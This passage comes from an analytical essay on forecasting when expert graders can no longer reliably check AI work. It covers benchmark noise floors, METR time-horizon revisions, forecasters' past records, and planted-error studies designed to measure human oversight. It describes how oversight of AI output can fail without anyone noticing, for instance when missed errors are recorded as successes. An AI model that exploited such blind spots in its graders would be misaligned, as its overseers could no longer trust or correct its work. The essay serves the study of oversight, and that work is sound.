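which is also the rate at which two graders agree. So a forecaster can read the floor straight from the agreement rate, without working out how accurate the graders are. GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, and GPT-5.5's 84.9% in April 2026 was well past that. The shortcut relies on the same doubtful assumptions as that formula.

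A noisy benchmark can still rank models correctly if they all lose points on the same faulty tasks, even though their scores are too low. An audit can also abruptly lower the noise floor, as Epoch AI's did for FrontierMath.

### Why the dates disagree

The three calculations give very different dates for software. SWE-bench Verified reached its noise floor in the first half of 2025. The calculation from the ability gap puts the limit for a single expert in spring 2026, though it covers technical questions in general rather than code. The calculation from checking time gives July 2027.

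These dates don't contradict one another, because they concern different work. SWE-bench tasks are short and their answers were set years ago, the Rosetta scale rests on exam-style questions, and the checking-time formula applies to the longest projects a model can complete. An expert who no longer has time to review a 300-hour project may still be able to check a ten-line patch easily.

The order can also differ between benchmarks. On GPQA's diamond subset, models passed the experts' 70–81% long before the test stopped being informative. If 2% of its answer keys are wrong, its noise floor is 96%, which GPT-6 Astra reached only in September 2026. The ability gap closed first on GPQA because the keys were more reliable than any single expert, whereas models reached SWE-bench Verified's noise floor early because so many of its tests were faulty.

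Each date also responds to a different remedy, so averaging the three would make little sense. An audit changes the noise-floor date, better-qualified graders change the ability-gap date, and money or faster tools change the checking-time date. To forecast whether experts with a stated budget can still catch a stated share of errors, use the earlier of the checking-time and ability-gap dates. The noise-floor date marks when a benchmark's scores stop being trustworthy inputs, not when experts reach the grading limit. It matters especially for the ability gap, because the Rosetta scale consists entirely of benchmark scores.

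On messy work like the kind Hong tested, however, models may overtake the experts later than the scale suggests.

The actual limit could also come before both dates, because the two problems make each other worse. A grader who is less able than the model needs longer to follow each step, so r rises as the gap in ability widens. A grader who is short of time will miss errors they would have caught with another day.

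## How far can such a forecast be trusted?

A forecast that experts will lose the ability to grade AI work is harder to check than a forecast of rain, because the evidence would normally come from the same expert judgment that is predicted to fail. If experts began to miss most of a model's errors in March, their verdicts in April would look much like those from February, or slightly more favourable.

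### When the measurements fail

Trend lines can change when the test tasks are revised. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The first model to pass three hours was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 on the old tasks, but GPT-5 in August 2025 on the new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which moves the forecast date for a level four doublings away about four and a half months earlier.

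Results also depend more on the method of analysis as models approach the top of a test. In March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. If the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the same method would have lowered the estimate to nine hours, because the fitted curve would have been steeper. Leaving out tasks published online gives about seven hours. All of these figures lie within METR's wide range of uncertainty, but a question about whether the model had passed ten hours could resolve either way. A question about a benchmark should therefore specify the version of the test, the method of analysis and the date for reading the result.

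Progress beyond a test's limit is hard to measure, so the curve can flatten while models keep improving. METR's suite could still show that a much stronger model was stronger, as The Decoder reports, but above 16 hours it can't measure how much stronger.

When people grade work as pass or fail, the errors they miss count as successes, so catching fewer errors can look like progress by the models. If a tenth of a model's reports contain a serious error and experts catch 80% of these, the recorded error rate is 8%. If the next model makes just as many errors but they are harder to see, and experts catch only 40% of them, the recorded rate halves to 4% although the true rate is still 10%.

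The experts who would normally resolve this forecast are also the people whose reliability is in doubt. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI specialists and skilled forecasters, has a question about artificial general intelligence that resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Polling experts may be a reasonable way to identify a system that visibly outperforms people in most office jobs. It would be a poor way to date the point when experts can no longer grade AI work, because they wouldn't know that they had stopped noticing errors.

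### How well have people predicted benchmark scores?

Most forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected predictions for MATH (a set of competition math problems) and other tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that progress was faster than AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had thought at all likely. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

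A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI did reach that level by then. Across that result and three benchmark scores, specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters didn't beat a simple program that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

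Later forecasts have a more mixed record. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted scores for the end of 2025. A small group on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). LEAP's forecasts for difficult programming problems come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd (2026), a member of LEAP's panel, published his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and cited a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers.

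| Forecasters | What they predicted | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 421 survey participants | RE-Bench (machine-learning research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| 421 survey participants | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 421 survey participants | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| 421 survey participants | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
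| 421 survey participants | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| 15 Metaculus users | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 66% | 40.7% |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Longest time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Todd, August 2025 (one person) | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
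| AI researchers, December 2024 | Year AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 2054 | 2026 |

Faults in the tests, and corrections to them, may affect some of these results. Todd's 94% presumably comes from the corrected FrontierMath, on which high scores are easier to reach. Faulty tasks may partly explain why the survey participants forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted this because earlier analyses had estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty, but OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16%. That would limit a model that hadn't memorised anything to roughly 84%. The limit wasn't absolute, since models had between them solved 87% of the tasks at least once.

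*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, is the best-known forecast to have predicted progress sooner than it came. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. By November 2026, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had concluded from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI research about five months ahead of the scenario, which they called very unexpected.

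Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too slow. He wasn't sure the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of scores in percentage points, although at the low end going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

This record is a reason to expect the length of tasks that models can do to grow somewhat faster than experts predict. But the forecast also depends on how long experts need to check the work and how much they miss. Nobody has a track record of forecasting either, and stronger models also make better checking tools.

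### What did 25% on FrontierMath mean?

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model it hadn't yet released, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The previous best was 2%. When o3 came out in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version and got about 10%. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better tools, or a different selection of problems. The smaller o3-mini also scored higher in OpenAI's test (32%) than in Epoch AI's (11%).

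Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had also commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. There is no evidence that o3 benefited, but in early 2025 outsiders couldn't rule it out.

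A forecaster extending the trend in FrontierMath scores had to choose between starting points of 2%, 10% and 25%, and nobody yet knew that 42% of the problems needed correction or removal. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved No. Its page listed an error rate of "probably 10%" as one consideration, which would still have allowed a score above 85%. But if even 36% of the faults that the audit later found had blocked correct answers, practically no model could have passed 85%, however good it was at mathematics.

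### Questions that can still be resolved

A question about when experts can no longer grade AI work has to be settled without relying on those experts to know which work is correct, and planted errors make this possible. Researchers take AI outputs they have good reason to think are correct, insert errors into some of them, and ask experts to judge them all. Because the researchers know where they put the errors, the test still works when no expert can find them.

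The Brier rule is a standard way to score a forecast of a yes-or-no question:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to Yes, and o is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster believes the chance is q, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q, so they can't improve it by misreporting their belief. Superforecasters averaged 0.081 on a test of real-world questions and the best AI model averaged 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025).

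The three questions below share these rules. One team plants the errors, a second team confirms each one with no time limit, and neither team grades. An outside body holds the list of errors until all the verdicts are in. Graders get credit for an error only if they identify what is wrong, not just for rejecting the output. A question is void if nobody completes the study in time.

The first question concerns mathematics:

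> Will pairs of number theorists catch fewer than 40 of 50 errors planted in AI-written proofs, or reject more than 5 of 50 sound proofs, in a study completed by 31 December 2028? The best public models of 2028 write the 100 proofs, each at most 12 pages long. Lean has accepted a formal version of every proof before the errors are planted. Each number theorist has 16 hours per proof and no AI assistance.

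A forecaster who gives this 40% scores 0.36 if the answer is Yes and 0.16 if it is No. The forecast has to allow for luck, because pairs with a true detection rate of 85% would still have a 12% chance of catching fewer than 40 of the 50 planted errors. With 200 planted errors, the chance of falling below 80% would be only about 2%, but even the 50-error study takes 3,200 expert hours, or $320,000 at $100 an hour.

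Software is cheaper to test, so the second question can use more items:

> In a study completed by 31 December 2027, will maintainers of open-source Python projects catch fewer than 140 of 200 faults planted in AI-written patches, or reject more than 20 of 200 sound ones? Every patch changes 100 to 500 lines and passes the project's tests, including those with planted faults. One maintainer reviews each patch, has 90 minutes to do so, and may use any AI tool. A rejection counts only if the maintainer objects that the patch does the wrong thing.

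Someone who gives this a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the answer is Yes and 0.49 if it is No. The last condition matters because maintainers also reject patches for poor style, as METR's study found.

Graders may already fall below a fixed threshold, as the experts on teaching did in *EduPanel*. The third question therefore asks about change:

> Will hospital physicians be at least ten points worse at checking AI-written treatment plans in 2028 than in 2027? Each year, the same physicians check 400 plans that the best public model has written for invented patients. They have 20 minutes per plan and may use reference books but not AI. Half the plans contain a planted error, and half of those errors are omissions. The physicians' score is the percentage of errors they catch minus the percentage of sound plans they reject. Both studies must be complete by 31 December 2028.

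If the physicians caught 75% of the errors and rejected 10% of the sound plans in 2027, their result would be 75 minus 10, or 65. If they caught 66% and rejected 12% in 2028, it would be 54, and the answer would be Yes. Subtracting the false alarms keeps physicians from improving their result just by rejecting more plans. A forecaster who gives Yes a 25% chance scores about 0.56 if the answer is Yes and 0.06 if it is No.

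If the answers to the three questions were No, Yes and No, this forecaster's average score would be 0.10. Forecasters should report void questions alongside this average. A study may collapse because qualified graders cost too much or don't have the time, which is another way to reach the limit.

### What planted errors miss

A model's own errors may be harder to spot than errors planted to test the experts. People tend to plant the kinds of errors they know how to recognise. A model's own errors are left over after training that rewarded work people approved of, and often after the model has checked its work. Failing a planted-error test is therefore strong evidence that experts can't grade the real work, but passing is much weaker evidence that they can.

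Planting more varied errors would help. Zhai and colleagues sorted the faults in Humanity's Last Exam into 19 types, ten of them in the worked solutions. These include leaving out a necessary condition, applying a theorem where it doesn't hold, and reasoning that looks right but contains a subtle flaw. A team that had to plant errors of every type couldn't rely only on wrong signs and misplaced decimal points.

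Researchers could do better still by using real errors that were found in some other way, such as by translating a proof into Lean or running an experiment. They could give the original output to experts who hadn't heard about the problem. Such a collection would still leave out errors that no one has found yet.

Two independent teams can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. If one team finds 30 real errors in a set of outputs, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

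30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The teams found 36 different errors between them, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the teams' misses are independent. If both teams tend to miss the same errors, the true number will be higher, and the estimate leaves out errors that neither team could see.

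Graders in a planted-error study also know that they are looking for errors, and in these examples half the outputs contain one. A reviewer who has just approved 40 good reports in a row is probably less alert. Planting errors in only one in 20 outputs would be more realistic, but a study with 50 planted errors would then require grading 1,000 outputs.

### Early signs

Forecasters don't have to wait for a question to resolve, because four figures should start changing earlier, provided researchers measure them the same way each time.

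| Figure to track | Warning direction | Recent value | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that experts catch | Down | 44% for ratings of teaching videos | The planted errors may have become subtler |
| Expert hours per verdict | Up | About 12 hours per proof at First Proof | Hours also fall if graders give up and approve the work |
| Share of items that auditors leave "uncertain" | Up | 28% in Humanity's Last Exam | The auditors may lack the right specialists |
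| Share of confirmed errors that AI found first | Up | Not published for FrontierMath, but AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems | People may have stopped looking |

The share of questions marked "uncertain" is more informative when the reasons are recorded too. For each of their 689 uncertain questions, Zhai and colleagues recorded why it was uncertain and what kind of expert might resolve it. If the right specialist can settle a question in an afternoon, the problem was finding that specialist. The share that stays uncertain after the right specialists have looked is the figure to worry about.

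Experts may still be able to grade even when AI is first to find a growing share of the errors. In FrontierMath's case, people could still check which of the AI's flags were valid. Auditors should therefore also publish how often experts can confirm or reject an error that an AI system alleges, and how long it takes them. If experts can do so for nearly every alleged error, they can still grade with help, but if they increasingly can't tell, better AI reviewers won't restore their ability to grade.
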